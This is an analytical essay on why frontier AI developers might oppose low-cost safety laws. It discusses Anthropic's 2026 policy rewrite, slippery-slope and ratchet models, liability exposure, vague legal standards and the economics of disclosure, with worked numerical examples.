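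The expected cost also depends on whether the law allows the developer to rewrite the plan. If it can publish a new version and follow that one after a month, and the month's delay would cost $20 million, the expected cost falls from $30 million to $2 million. A developer can also protect itself by committing to very little in the original plan. If looser wording cuts the chance of wanting to depart from the plan from 10 percent to 1 percent, the expected cost falls from $30 million to $3 million, but outsiders learn less from the plan about what the company would do.

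Finally, part of the $300 million may depend on what rivals can do. If the same law holds rivals to their own plans, the developer is less likely to fall two months behind a competitor that skipped its tests.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made this kind of change to its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Since the policy was first published in 2023, it had consisted of conditional promises. If a model became capable of, for example, helping someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards. Anthropic called the version in force before the change, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI, in *Anthropic’s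 RSP v3.0* (2026), took this to imply that Anthropic would pause if it could not make the safeguards work in time.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that implication. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. For example, security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, though it says the goals are not hard commitments.

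Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it had a clear lead over every competitor, it would delay only as long as it kept that lead. It would also delay if every competitor with a similarly capable model had strong safety measures that Anthropic had not yet matched.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in the post that announced it. The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to reach the highest levels of protection by itself, and Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that called the strictest security standard "currently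 not possible".

Anthropic cites competition in all of its explanations. In the policy itself, it argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*).

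Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on the design of the old policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay that gives his personal views. He had come to see binding commitments as harder to get right than he once thought, because AI changes quickly and a company can end up bound to something that doesn't help safety. This reasoning is close to the bad news principle. An early promise brings some benefits straight away, and he credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build better defences against misuse. But an early promise also risks binding the company to a mistake.

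Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the old policy's next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the security standards in that time could have required a pause, potentially for years. He says that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been "extremely damaging" to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models hadn't crossed one, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

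Anthropic announced on its website that a later funding round valued the company at $965 billion. If a pause reduced that value by even 1 percent, investors would lose $9.65 billion, so a 10 percent chance of such a pause would cost them $965 million in expectation. Both percentages are only illustrations, but they suggest that the $300 million in the earlier example was not unreasonably high.

### What critics made of it

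Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had earlier insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic he quotes, Oliver Habryka, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz thinks that only statements of intent remain, and that other companies will now be less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

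The old policy had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund therefore consider all the old commitments conditional in principle, though they agree that Anthropic let people think otherwise. They say Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones, whereas it now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz considers the difference larger, because the old exception was for emergencies and the new policy allows Anthropic to reach a dangerous level first.

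Some critics didn't want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also preferred an open change to a quiet breach later. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, partly because the new reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

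### What the rewrite says about opposition to laws

The episode is good evidence that a developer can highly value being free to change its safety plan, but weaker evidence that developers oppose laws for that reason. Even without a law, changing the plan took Anthropic time and lost it trust. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and rejects the idea that the company could revise its policy whenever it liked. A legal duty would add to these burdens, and only the addition can be attributed to the law.

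Anthropic's main argument also supports regulation. If a strict promise is a problem because competitors haven't made it, a law that binds them all removes much of the problem. Williams and Freund say that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for stronger rules. The company does approve of some laws. In its announcement, it counts the California and New York requirements to publish safety frameworks among the successes of its original policy. A developer that cared only about keeping its options open would have little reason to welcome these requirements.

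But Anthropic also keeps its voluntary promises in a separate document from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which addresses the state laws. This may just be for administrative convenience, since the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, but it also lets Anthropic change the voluntary policy without necessarily changing the framework. The changelog in the policy's July 2026 version lists four more revisions in the four and a half months after the rewrite. If other developers divide their documents in the same way, a law that holds them to a published plan may take away much less of their discretion than the $30 million example suggests.

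## Models of precedent: when a small rule makes larger ones likelier

A firm may care more about a later rule that nobody has drafted yet than about the discretion it would lose under the current proposal. Suppose a developer sees a 20 percent chance of a later law that would cost it $2 billion, and thinks that a cheap disclosure law today would raise the chance to 25 percent. The disclosure law then has an expected cost of 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million, on top of the paperwork.

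This equals the indirect cost in the first worked example, so a $5 million campaign that lowers the disclosure law's chance of passing by 10 points is again worth $10.2 million. The campaign would break even with a precedent effect of only 2.4 points. If the later law is five years away and the company discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the $100 million is worth about $62 million today, which still justifies the campaign.

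Nobody can observe the 20 percent or the 25 percent. If the disclosure law would raise the chance only to 21 percent, its expected cost is $20 million, the campaign is worth $2.2 million, and the company loses money by running it. An executive who wants to fight the law can pick a number that justifies doing so. The estimate is only as reliable as the explanation of how the first law would make the second more likely.

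### Routes from one law to the next

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh sets out several such explanations. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will later make a decision you oppose. Different people may be deciding by then, and they may draw the line somewhere else, which is Volokh's answer to the common objection that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later. He thinks slopes are unlikely when voters are well informed and have settled opinions, so he looks for how real voters differ from this.

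A first law can make the next one cheaper to carry out. Volokh imagines a town considering street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. Thirty percent of those who want cameras think they cost too much. A proposal needs 55 percent of the vote to pass.

| Proposal | Votes in favour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
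| Cameras with face recognition, straight away | 42% | Fails |
| Cameras without face recognition | 56% | Passes |
| Face recognition, once the town has paid for the cameras | 60% | Passes |

The moderates in the town voted for plain cameras and ended up with the result they most wanted to avoid, even though nobody changed their mind about surveillance. Volokh thinks gun registration could lead to confiscation in a similar way, since the police would know which homes to search. A government would learn from frontier AI developers' safety frameworks and incident reports who builds the most capable models and how they test them, which would make a licensing system cheaper to set up.

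A law can also change attitudes. People who have no time to study a subject often treat the law as evidence, so someone who knows nothing about peyote may assume that it is dangerous because Congress banned it. They may also take a broader lesson than the legislature intended. After a town installs cameras to catch drivers who run red lights, some residents will conclude that it is acceptable for the town to film lawbreakers at junctions, and others that it is acceptable to film everything in public. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complex subjects where a swing group has no firm opinion, and weaker when the public sees a law as a deal for special interests. The first condition describes AI policy fairly well.

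People's preferences also depend on the range of options. In one experiment that Volokh describes, half the participants preferred a mid-level camera to a cheap one, but when an expensive model was added, more than two and a half times as many chose the mid-level camera as the cheap one. Once a disclosure law is in force, compulsory testing may similarly look like the moderate choice between disclosure and licensing.

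People also tolerate small changes. Hardly anyone owns a .50-calibre rifle, so hardly anyone would oppose a ban on them. Reporters rarely cover the sixth or seventh step in a series. A committed minority can therefore win many small victories in a row. A company that fears this has a reason to object loudly to the first step, even at the risk of looking extreme.

Finally, a law can shift political power. A new agency has employees and beneficiaries who want it to grow. In Volokh's numerical example, half the voters own handguns and oppose a handgun ban 80 to 20, while the other half support it 75 to 25, so the ban fails with 47.5 percent of the vote. The legislature then requires a tiresome safety course for new buyers, and over the years ownership falls to 40 percent of voters. The ban now wins with 53 percent, though opinion within each group hasn't changed. An AI law that required outside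 audits could create an auditing industry with an interest in more audits.

Legislators' beliefs about an interest group's power can matter as much as the power itself. Legislators rarely know how much a group can hurt them, so they learn from its public defeats. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters said that the National Rifle Association no longer looked invincible. On this account, the contents of a bill hardly matter. The account would help to explain the spending against Alex Bores.

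### How much the historical cases prove

In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a measure on cigarette vending machines by saying that it was not a slippery slope towards a ban on smoking in public places. Volokh recounts that in 2000 the commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns.

California's smog rules are an example closer to business. Equitable Growth (2016) describes how these relatively small-scale rules became a model for the national effort that produced the EPA and the Clean Air Act around 1970. A carmaker in the 1960s would have been right to worry that California's rules would lead to national ones.

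Neither case shows that the first rule caused the second. Opinion about smoking was changing in many places, and cities outside California also had smog, so the later rules might have come anyway. We also hear less about first rules that didn't lead to others. Volokh admits that his analysis "cries out for empirical research" and that such research is hard to do. He shows that precedent effects are possible, and he advises anyone who predicts one to name the mechanism. If a company does this, outsiders can check its claim.

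### A useful rule that nobody can repeal

All of Volokh's routes lead to a second, stricter decision. A firm can also lose from the first rule alone, if that rule outlasts its usefulness. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, studied bargaining between parties whose preferences change over time and whose last agreement stays in force until they agree on a new one.

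An earlier draft by Dziuda and Loeper (2011) uses public spending as an example. In a recession, conservatives and liberals may both want to spend more, but in normal times they disagree. The table gives illustrative values for what each party gains or loses from high spending relative to low spending.

| | Recession this year | Normal conditions next year | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
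| Conservatives | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Liberals | +6 | +3 | +9 |

Spending starts low, and either party can veto a change. Both parties want higher spending this year. But if spending is high next year, the conservatives will want to cut it and the liberals will refuse. The conservatives foresee this, so they compare a gain of 2 now with a loss of 5 later and veto the increase.

Over a longer period, expecting deadlock makes it more likely. A party that expects deadlock cares more about which policy is in place when it begins, so it blocks more changes, and this gives the other party a reason to do the same. In one numerical example from the draft, two parties prefer the same policy on average and truly disagree 34 percent of the time, but they vote against each other 77 percent of the time. In the published version, even parties with almost identical preferences can stop agreeing altogether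 if they are patient enough.

The effect disappears under simple majority rule, because whoever has the deciding vote can reverse the policy at any time. A later article, *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper 2018), found that the effect grows with how much consensus the institution requires, how volatile the policy environment is, and how polarized future policymakers are expected to be. All three are high in American AI policy.

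Dziuda and Loeper's model is about legislators with vetoes. Companies have no veto, so applying the model to them is an inference, and it is most reasonable for a company or industry with enough political influence to stop a bill but not enough to repeal a law. Such a company might oppose a testing rule even if it agrees that the rule suits today's models. For example, a threshold of 10^26 computing operations might cover the riskiest models now but mostly harmless ones in five years, and by then some group may be defending the threshold for its own reasons.

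### The ratchet effect

A regulator that can tighten a requirement can make a rule more expensive without new legislation. Economists first noticed the resulting problem in Soviet planning, where planners raised a factory's target for later years if it met the current one. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that this gave the manager less reason to make an effort. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between higher rewards for good performance now and more ambitious targets later. Economists have since applied the idea to pollution rules, and Yao (1988) used game theory in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* to analyse how carmakers respond to them.

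Suppose a carmaker invents a device that would cut its cost of meeting an emissions standard by $3 million a year. If it uses the device, the regulator will notice and tighten the standard from the second year, which will cost the company an extra $5 million a year. Over ten years the company would save $30 million and pay an extra $45 million, so it is better off not using the device. If the regulator could credibly promise not to tighten the standard for five years, the extra cost would fall to $25 million and the company would use the device.

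So a firm may hide how cheaply it can comply, by choosing an expensive method, doing less research or telling the regulator that the standard is barely achievable. A reporting duty can be unwelcome for the same reason, even if the reports cost almost nothing to write, because they may show the regulator how much more the firm could do. (Executives worry about something similar when they decide whether to disclose information voluntarily, since investors may expect it every year afterwards.)

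Hiding can hurt the public as well. In a model by Puller, a regulator sets a standard, watches how firms innovate and then updates the standard. When there is only one firm and the ratchet is the only effect, society is worse off because the regulator cannot commit in advance. A firm may also gain by delaying investment. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit 1988) examines rules that require firms to invest before the rules take effect. If a firm hasn't invested by then, enforcing the rule can do society great harm, so the regulator may give way.

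Carmakers' behaviour is at least consistent with this. According to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the industry typically opposed emissions rules by citing high costs or technical infeasibility, but in most cases the final rules had a modest effect on vehicle costs or took effect gradually. But an honest company can also overestimate costs, particularly before a cheap solution has been developed.

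Competition may weaken the ratchet. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports labour-market experiments in which ratchet effects were substantial without competition and nearly disappeared with it. This may not carry over to regulation, since workers can look for another employer but a company that sells in New York can't choose another New York regulator. Rivalry between the regulated companies could still matter, because a developer that can meet a tougher standard much more cheaply than the others may want the regulator to find out. Innes and Sam (2008) list raising rivals' costs through a tighter standard among the possible reasons why companies cut pollution voluntarily.

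The ratchet also depends on who can change the rule. A legislature that writes fixed duties into a statute has to pass another law to tighten them, but an agency with rulemaking power can tighten them on its own. A developer that fears the ratchet should therefore object most to clauses that give an agency this power, such as the one that created the RAISE Act's new office, and much less to the length of the reports.

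### Accepting a weak rule to prevent a strict one

A small concession can set a precedent for larger ones, but it can also satisfy the people who would otherwise demand them, so firms do not always have reason to fight the first rule. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who have to pay to organise a political campaign, and firms that can keep them from starting one by voluntarily polluting less.

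Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $30 million to local residents and would cost the industry $100 million. A campaign for the law would cost the residents $10 million and be sure to succeed, so they would gain $20 million overall. Now suppose the industry first makes voluntary cuts that cost it $25 million and are worth $21 million to the residents. The strict law would then add only $9 million in benefits, less than the cost of the campaign, so the residents don't campaign. They are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned for the law, and the industry has saved $75 million.

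As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues report that an increased threat of regulation, which they measured by the growth in membership of conservation groups, led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. But the theory is about voluntary restraint, so extending it to weak laws is another inference. A law has the advantage that a company can't drop it as easily as a promise, but it may also make the next campaign for regulation easier by creating an agency, a stream of reports and a group of experienced lobbyists.

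Suppose a campaign would cost the residents $40 million instead of $10 million, so they would not start one. A weak law worth $5 million to them would leave $25 million to gain from a strict law. If the weak law also halved the cost of campaigning to $20 million, they would now campaign, and the industry would have been right to fight the weak law. If it cut the cost only to $35 million, they still would not campaign. A weak law makes a strict one more likely when it lowers the cost of the next campaign by more than it lowers the benefit of winning.

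The starting odds also matter. If a $2 billion law has a 2 percent chance of passing, a small rule that forestalls it can save a company at most $40 million in expected costs, and a precedent effect larger than 2 percentage points would cost more than that. If the law has a 60 percent chance, forestalling it could save up to $1.2 billion. Companies should therefore fight small rules when few people are demanding large ones, and accept them after a disaster or a rise in public anger. In a footnote to the full article, Volokh adds that refusing a modest rule can cause a backlash that brings in the strict one.

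The design of the law can also affect whether precedent fears or forestalling dominates. Precedent fears should dominate when a bill creates an agency with broad powers and its sponsors have already called for more. Forestalling should dominate when the bill comes with a barrier to further steps, such as a federal law that overrides stricter state ones. Volokh suggests packages in which each side wins something, so that nobody looks like the clear winner. The vetoes in Dziuda and Loeper's model can also work in an industry's favour, because vetoes that make a law hard to repeal often make it hard to tighten.

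### What a sunset clause would reveal

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the spending example, an automatic return to low spending after one year would solve the problem. The conservatives would gain 2 and could refuse to renew, and the liberals would gain 6 instead of nothing. Dziuda and Loeper recommend sunset clauses for this reason in their draft.

Adding a sunset clause to a bill that costs little to follow, as some federal AI drafts do, would test why companies oppose it. A company that worries only about being stuck with an outdated rule should stop spending money against the bill. One that fears the regulator will tighten the requirement should oppose the bill somewhat less, since the regulator would have less time to do so. The clause should do less to reassure a company worried that the law will change attitudes or create a new lobby,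 because these can outlast the law. A company that rejects the policy altogether should keep opposing the bill.

If the clause cut the precedent effect in the opening example from 5 points to 1, the campaign would no longer pay for itself, and a company that kept funding it would need another reason. The test works only if the company believes the law will expire. Dziuda and Loeper mention that the British income tax lapses every year and Parliament votes on it again, but nobody in Britain plans as if it will disappear.

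### Aaronson's stalking horse

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the precedent argument to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, while it awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. He had just finished a two-year leave at OpenAI, which opposed the bill, but he supported it. *In Support of SB 1047* describes the bill as doing "remarkably little" given how fierce the debate was. The only good explanation Aaronson could find for many technology leaders' opposition was that they saw the bill as a stalking horse. On this explanation, they feared that any law that took AI catastrophes seriously, whatever its contents, would give the people worried about them a say in regulation, and that those people would go on to kill the industry.

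Aaronson objected that the same argument would count against any AI regulation. Anyone who opposed SB 1047 on these grounds would presumably oppose every other AI rule too, either because they denied that AI was risky or because they were against government intervention in general.

He is right about the version he describes, because if the danger lies in merely admitting that AI could be catastrophic, every law based on that admission is equally dangerous. But most of Volokh's mechanisms depend on the details of the bill. A bill that creates a new agency does more to ease the next step than one that protects whistleblowers, and a permanent bill does more than one that expires in three years. A company could consistently fear one bill and accept another. Volokh also defends a rule of thumb under which people presumptively oppose even modest proposals from groups that want much more. A company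 that followed it might reject a bill from one sponsor and accept a nearly identical bill from another.

A commenter on the post, Ilay, had a narrower worry, that SB 1047 would set a precedent for regulating a technology before it had done any significant harm, as if a government had regulated the first carmakers before anyone had died in a car accident. Someone with this view could oppose the bill and still accept rules after an accident, so Aaronson's objection doesn't apply to it. Aaronson replied that people who think current AI is harmless should not mind a liability law that matters only if harm occurs. This answers only part of Ilay's point, because the bill also required companies to submit safety plans in advance.

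Another commenter, Charlie, wanted the bill to pass so that the next version could build on it, and Aaronson agreed that a better bill could always follow. Opponents could read this as an admission that the bill was a step toward stricter rules, although "better" need not mean stricter, and a blog comment is weak evidence about what legislators would do.

The stalking-horse reading is a bill supporter's guess about what companies were thinking, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's stated position that Congress should regulate AI instead. A federal law would acknowledge the same risks and set a larger precedent, so a company that feared the precedent would ask for a federal law only as a tactic.

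## Models of liability and reputation

Lawsuits can make a cheap rule expensive even if no stricter rule ever follows it. A company whose product might do serious harm can work out its expected liability for a year as

expected liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs × damages

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and the developer has a 10 percent chance of being held liable if it does. Its expected liability is 0.01 × 0.10 × $10 billion = $10 million a year. A new law would add a duty that costs $1 million a year to perform but raises the chance of liability to 40 percent. Expected liability would rise to $40 million a year, so the duty would indirectly cost the developer another $30 million a year. A $5 million campaign that lowered the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points would save an expected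 $3.1 million a year and pay for itself in under two years.

The result depends heavily on the 1 percent chance of harm. A developer that put the chance at 0.01 percent would expect to pay only $300,000 more a year, so the campaign would waste money. The company should use the chance that something terrible happens and people blame its model, because victims may sue over harm it did not cause and juries make mistakes. Aaronson told a critic of SB 1047 roughly that a company that fights a bill for fear of lawsuits is admitting its product is dangerous, but a company could fear lawsuits even if it thought its product was safe.

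### How a cheap duty raises the chance of liability

In an ordinary negligence case, victims must prove that the company took less than reasonable care and that this caused their harm. With a new technology, nobody is sure what reasonable care means. A statute can settle the question, because most US courts treat an unexcused breach of a statutory safety standard as negligence in itself. Victims then need to show only that the developer skipped a required test and that the test would have prevented the harm. They may be able to use the statute this way even if it gives them no new right to sue, unless the legislature has ruled that out.

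Compulsory risk assessments also create evidence for lawsuits. Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so the victims' lawyers can obtain a dated record of what the company knew. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) points to litigation over undisclosed dangers in drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. One newspaper headline it cites, about a medical device maker, is "Papers Show Guidant Considered Warning Doctors of Hazards". A risk assessment can also help the company if it shows that engineers found a problem and managers fixed it.

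A law may also require a company officer to certify that the company has followed its safety plan. Signing costs nothing, but victims' lawyers then know whom to question under oath, and a false certificate may be a separate offence. Because the officer's own money and career are at risk, he or she may want the company to spend more on fighting the bill than the shareholders would.

The chance of liability could rise from 10 to 40 percent if victims both sued more often and won more often. Before the law, they might sue in 40 percent of cases and win a quarter of those lawsuits. After it, they might sue in half of cases, because incident reports make the harm easier to trace, and win 80 percent of those lawsuits, because they can prove a breach. A developer that followed the law would not have committed the breach, so victims might still win only a quarter of their lawsuits against it. Its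 chance of liability would then be 12.5 percent, and the law would add $2.5 million a year instead of $30 million. The $30 million figure therefore applies to companies that expect to break the duty, perhaps by accident, or whose documents would look bad in court.

The duty may also make the model safer. With the chance of liability at 40 percent, the developer's expected liability would return to $10 million if the duty cut the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.25 percent. The public would avoid $75 million in expected harm every year, while the developer would gain nothing and still have to pay the $1 million.

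### When compliance protects the company

A duty can also lower the chance of liability, because a company that meets an official standard can argue that it took reasonable care. A safe harbour makes compliance a complete defence. The table extends the same example, with the chance of harm fixed at 1 percent.

| | Chance of liability | Expected liability per year | Company's gain or loss, after the $1 million |
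| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new duty | 10% | $10 million | none |
| Duty that helps the victims' case | 40% | $40 million | loses $31 million |
| Duty that helps the company's defence | 5% | $5 million | gains $4 million |
| Duty with a full safe harbour | 0% | none | gains $9 million |

The company has to do the same work in the last three rows. With the safe harbour, it should lobby for the law even if the work cost $9 million.

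US law usually offers less than this. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) describes the general principle that a company can satisfy a regulation and still lose a lawsuit. There are exceptions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court decided that federal approval of a medical device protects its maker from many claims under state law. Reformers have proposed a broader "regulatory compliance defence", but Kahn, a professor who has studied how regulation and accident law interact, opposes reducing the role of lawsuits. He thinks that studies have greatly overstated the cost of safety rules by ignoring liability law. For instance, a company that already runs a test for fear of lawsuits loses little when a regulator makes the test compulsory.

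In Shavell's model, a full safe harbour can leave the public worse off. A regulator who can't tell which companies are most dangerous has to set one standard for all of them. If companies must meet the standard and can also be held liable, the more dangerous ones will do more than it requires. In his numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 in harm, depending on the company. Without lawsuits, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If each company has assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued after an accident, the best standard falls to $70, and companies that would cause more than about $13,000 in harm spend more than that.

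So a rule may cost little to follow because lawmakers expect lawsuits to provide much of the deterrence. A safe harbour removes those lawsuits, so on this reasoning a legislature that adds one should raise the standard at the same time. A company that asks for the safe harbour but wants to keep the low-cost standard is asking for a large reduction in its total obligations.

### What bankruptcy takes off the bill

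A company can't pay out more than it has. In Shavell's model, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q the chance of a lawsuit, h the harm and y the company's assets. If the developer in the first example had assets of only $2 billion, the rise in the chance of liability would cost it 0.01 × 0.30 × $2 billion = $6 million a year instead of $30 million. The figure would still be $6 million if the harm were $1 trillion.

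A company can't lose more than its assets in a lawsuit, so fear of liability should be a stronger motive for a developer inside a rich conglomerate than for a startup. This limit also weakens the argument for relying on lawsuits alone. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares liability with regulation based on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to run. These criteria favor regulating AI developers in part, because catastrophic harm from a model could exceed any developer's assets and be hard to trace. They also support keeping liability, since developers probably know far more about their models than a regulator does.

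### Why a vague standard can make a company too careful

Many safety laws require "reasonable" care and leave a court to decide later what that was. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) found that this vagueness can make companies either too cautious or not cautious enough. Lawyers often warn about too much caution. Calfee and Craswell published an article on the same problem a year later, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

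Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the expected harm to other people, and F(x) the chance that a court will find that much risk unacceptable. Let x\* be the amount that is best for society once the company's benefits count as well. If a company that loses in court pays for all the harm, it will take less risk than x\* when

F′(x\*) × L(x\*) > [1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*)

A little more caution makes a company less likely to lose in court, but the company gets back only part of the cost of that caution through lower damages. It has a reason to be too cautious when the savings from being less likely to lose exceed the rest of the cost, which can happen if extra caution noticeably improves its odds. A company that would escape liability anyway has little reason to be careful.

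The figures in the next table are illustrative and in millions of dollars a year. Under the clear standard, a company that does at least standard testing pays no damages. Under the vague standard, its chance of being held liable is 90 percent with basic testing, 50 percent with standard testing and 10 percent with extra testing. In the last row, victims seldom sue, and the chances are 30, 25 and 20 percent.

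| | Basic testing | Standard testing | Extra testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of testing | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Total cost to society | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Company's cost, clear standard | 22 | 6 | 10 |
| Company's cost, vague standard | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Company's cost, vague standard and few lawsuits | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The company chooses standard testing, which is best for society, when the standard is clear. When the standard is vague, it chooses extra testing, or only basic testing if lawsuits are rare.

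Vagueness costs this company $5 million a year, because it raises the company's lowest cost from $6 million to $11 million. The company would even prefer a clear law that required extra testing, under which its cost would be $10 million. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov use a similar argument to explain why large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules in return. Uncertainty that leaves the average unchanged harms a firm here, unlike in the earlier investment examples, because a company that falls short of the standard pays damages but one that beats it by a wide margin gains nothing extra. Their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, published under the same title, adds that uncertainty harms firms when enforcers are more likely to pursue larger violations.

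Whether companies are likely to be too cautious depends on the kind of risk. Calfee and Craswell analysed a case in which every accident does the same damage and courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Companies took too little care only when the ideal level of risk was very close to zero. That may well describe AI catastrophes, so a developer that predicts paralysis under a "reasonable care" standard has to explain why its case is different. It could point to its own risk aversion, which makes companies more cautious in their model. But the incentive to be too careful disappears if courts make a careless company pay only for the harm beyond what a careful one would have caused.

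### Who loses from disclosure

Many low-cost rules only require companies to publish information, and the harm companies fear may come from customers rather than courts. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and a separate article that year by the economist Paul Milgrom showed why companies might disclose honestly without a law requiring it.

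In a simple example, five companies sell products that would be worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to buyers who knew how safe they were. If nobody publishes test results, buyers will pay the average, $60, so the two safest companies gain by publishing. The other three products are worth $40 on average, so the company with the $60 product publishes as well. The last two are worth $30 on average, so the company with the $40 product also publishes. Buyers can then tell that the one company that hasn't published sells the worst product.

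Economists call this unravelling. If it works, a disclosure law reveals nothing new, so companies have no reason to fight one. Yet the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a 1998 requirement that restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grade on a card in the window, even though doing so costs almost nothing.

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that unravelling requires that companies can't lie and that publishing is free. Polinsky and Shavell add that buyers must know the silent company has something to hide. A company may instead be silent because it never ran the tests. Suppose half the companies in the example have not tested, and their products are equally likely to be any of the five kinds. A silent company's product is then either untested, worth $60 on average, or known by the company to be bad, worth $40 or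 $20. Buyers will pay about $51 for a silent company's product, so companies that know their products are bad can stay silent and overcharge.

A law that forced companies to publish what they knew would cost the two worst kinds of tested company about $11 and $31 a sale. Untested companies would gain about $9 a sale, because buyers would no longer confuse them with the bad ones. Companies that already publish would be unaffected. So the law would mainly hurt companies with poor records. Rankings based on the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factories' chemical releases, have the same effect if buyers or investors take them into account.

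The disclosure mandate also gives companies less reason to find out how safe their products are. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that hasn't tested its product can expect to gain about $17 a sale by testing, since it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Under the mandate, a bad result costs the company as much as a good one earns, so the expected gain is zero. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing still has some value under the mandate because the company can adjust its price, but less than under voluntary disclosure. They conclude that either system can be better for society. A legislature could require testing as well as disclosure, but regulators don't know enough to specify every test. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

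A frontier developer that must publish whatever it finds may likewise investigate less. The rest of the theory fits these companies less well, because it assumes buyers are the people in danger. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the model, and customers may not pay much more for a lower chance of it. So the damage to reputation would have to come from recruits, investors and politicians.

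### Laws that stigmatise a whole product

A law can also hurt the safest company in an industry if the public takes it as an official sign that the product is dangerous. Volokh's point that people infer danger from a ban on peyote applies to milder laws too. A buyer who hears that developers have to file plans against "catastrophic risk" may become wary of all AI models. If a developer with $10 billion in sales and a 20 percent profit margin lost 1 percent of its business this way, it would lose $20 million a year in profit. Publishing excellent test results wouldn't win back all of those buyers, because they doubt the whole technology.

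Regulation may also have the opposite effect and reassure buyers. People take medicines they know nothing about partly because a regulator has checked them, and a bank or hospital might be more willing to buy an AI model that is covered by a safety law. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. A warning can also protect a seller in court, since a customer who has read it can't easily claim ignorance. Cigarettes are already widely known to be harmful, so their makers might lose little from a warning label and gain a legal defence.

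### What each account predicts

If companies mainly fear liability, they should accept a duty that comes with a safe harbour and resist the same duty without one. Developers with the most assets should object most strongly. Comparing reactions to a bill with and without a safe harbour is a fair test only if the duties stay the same, and amendments to the liability clauses of AI bills often include other changes.

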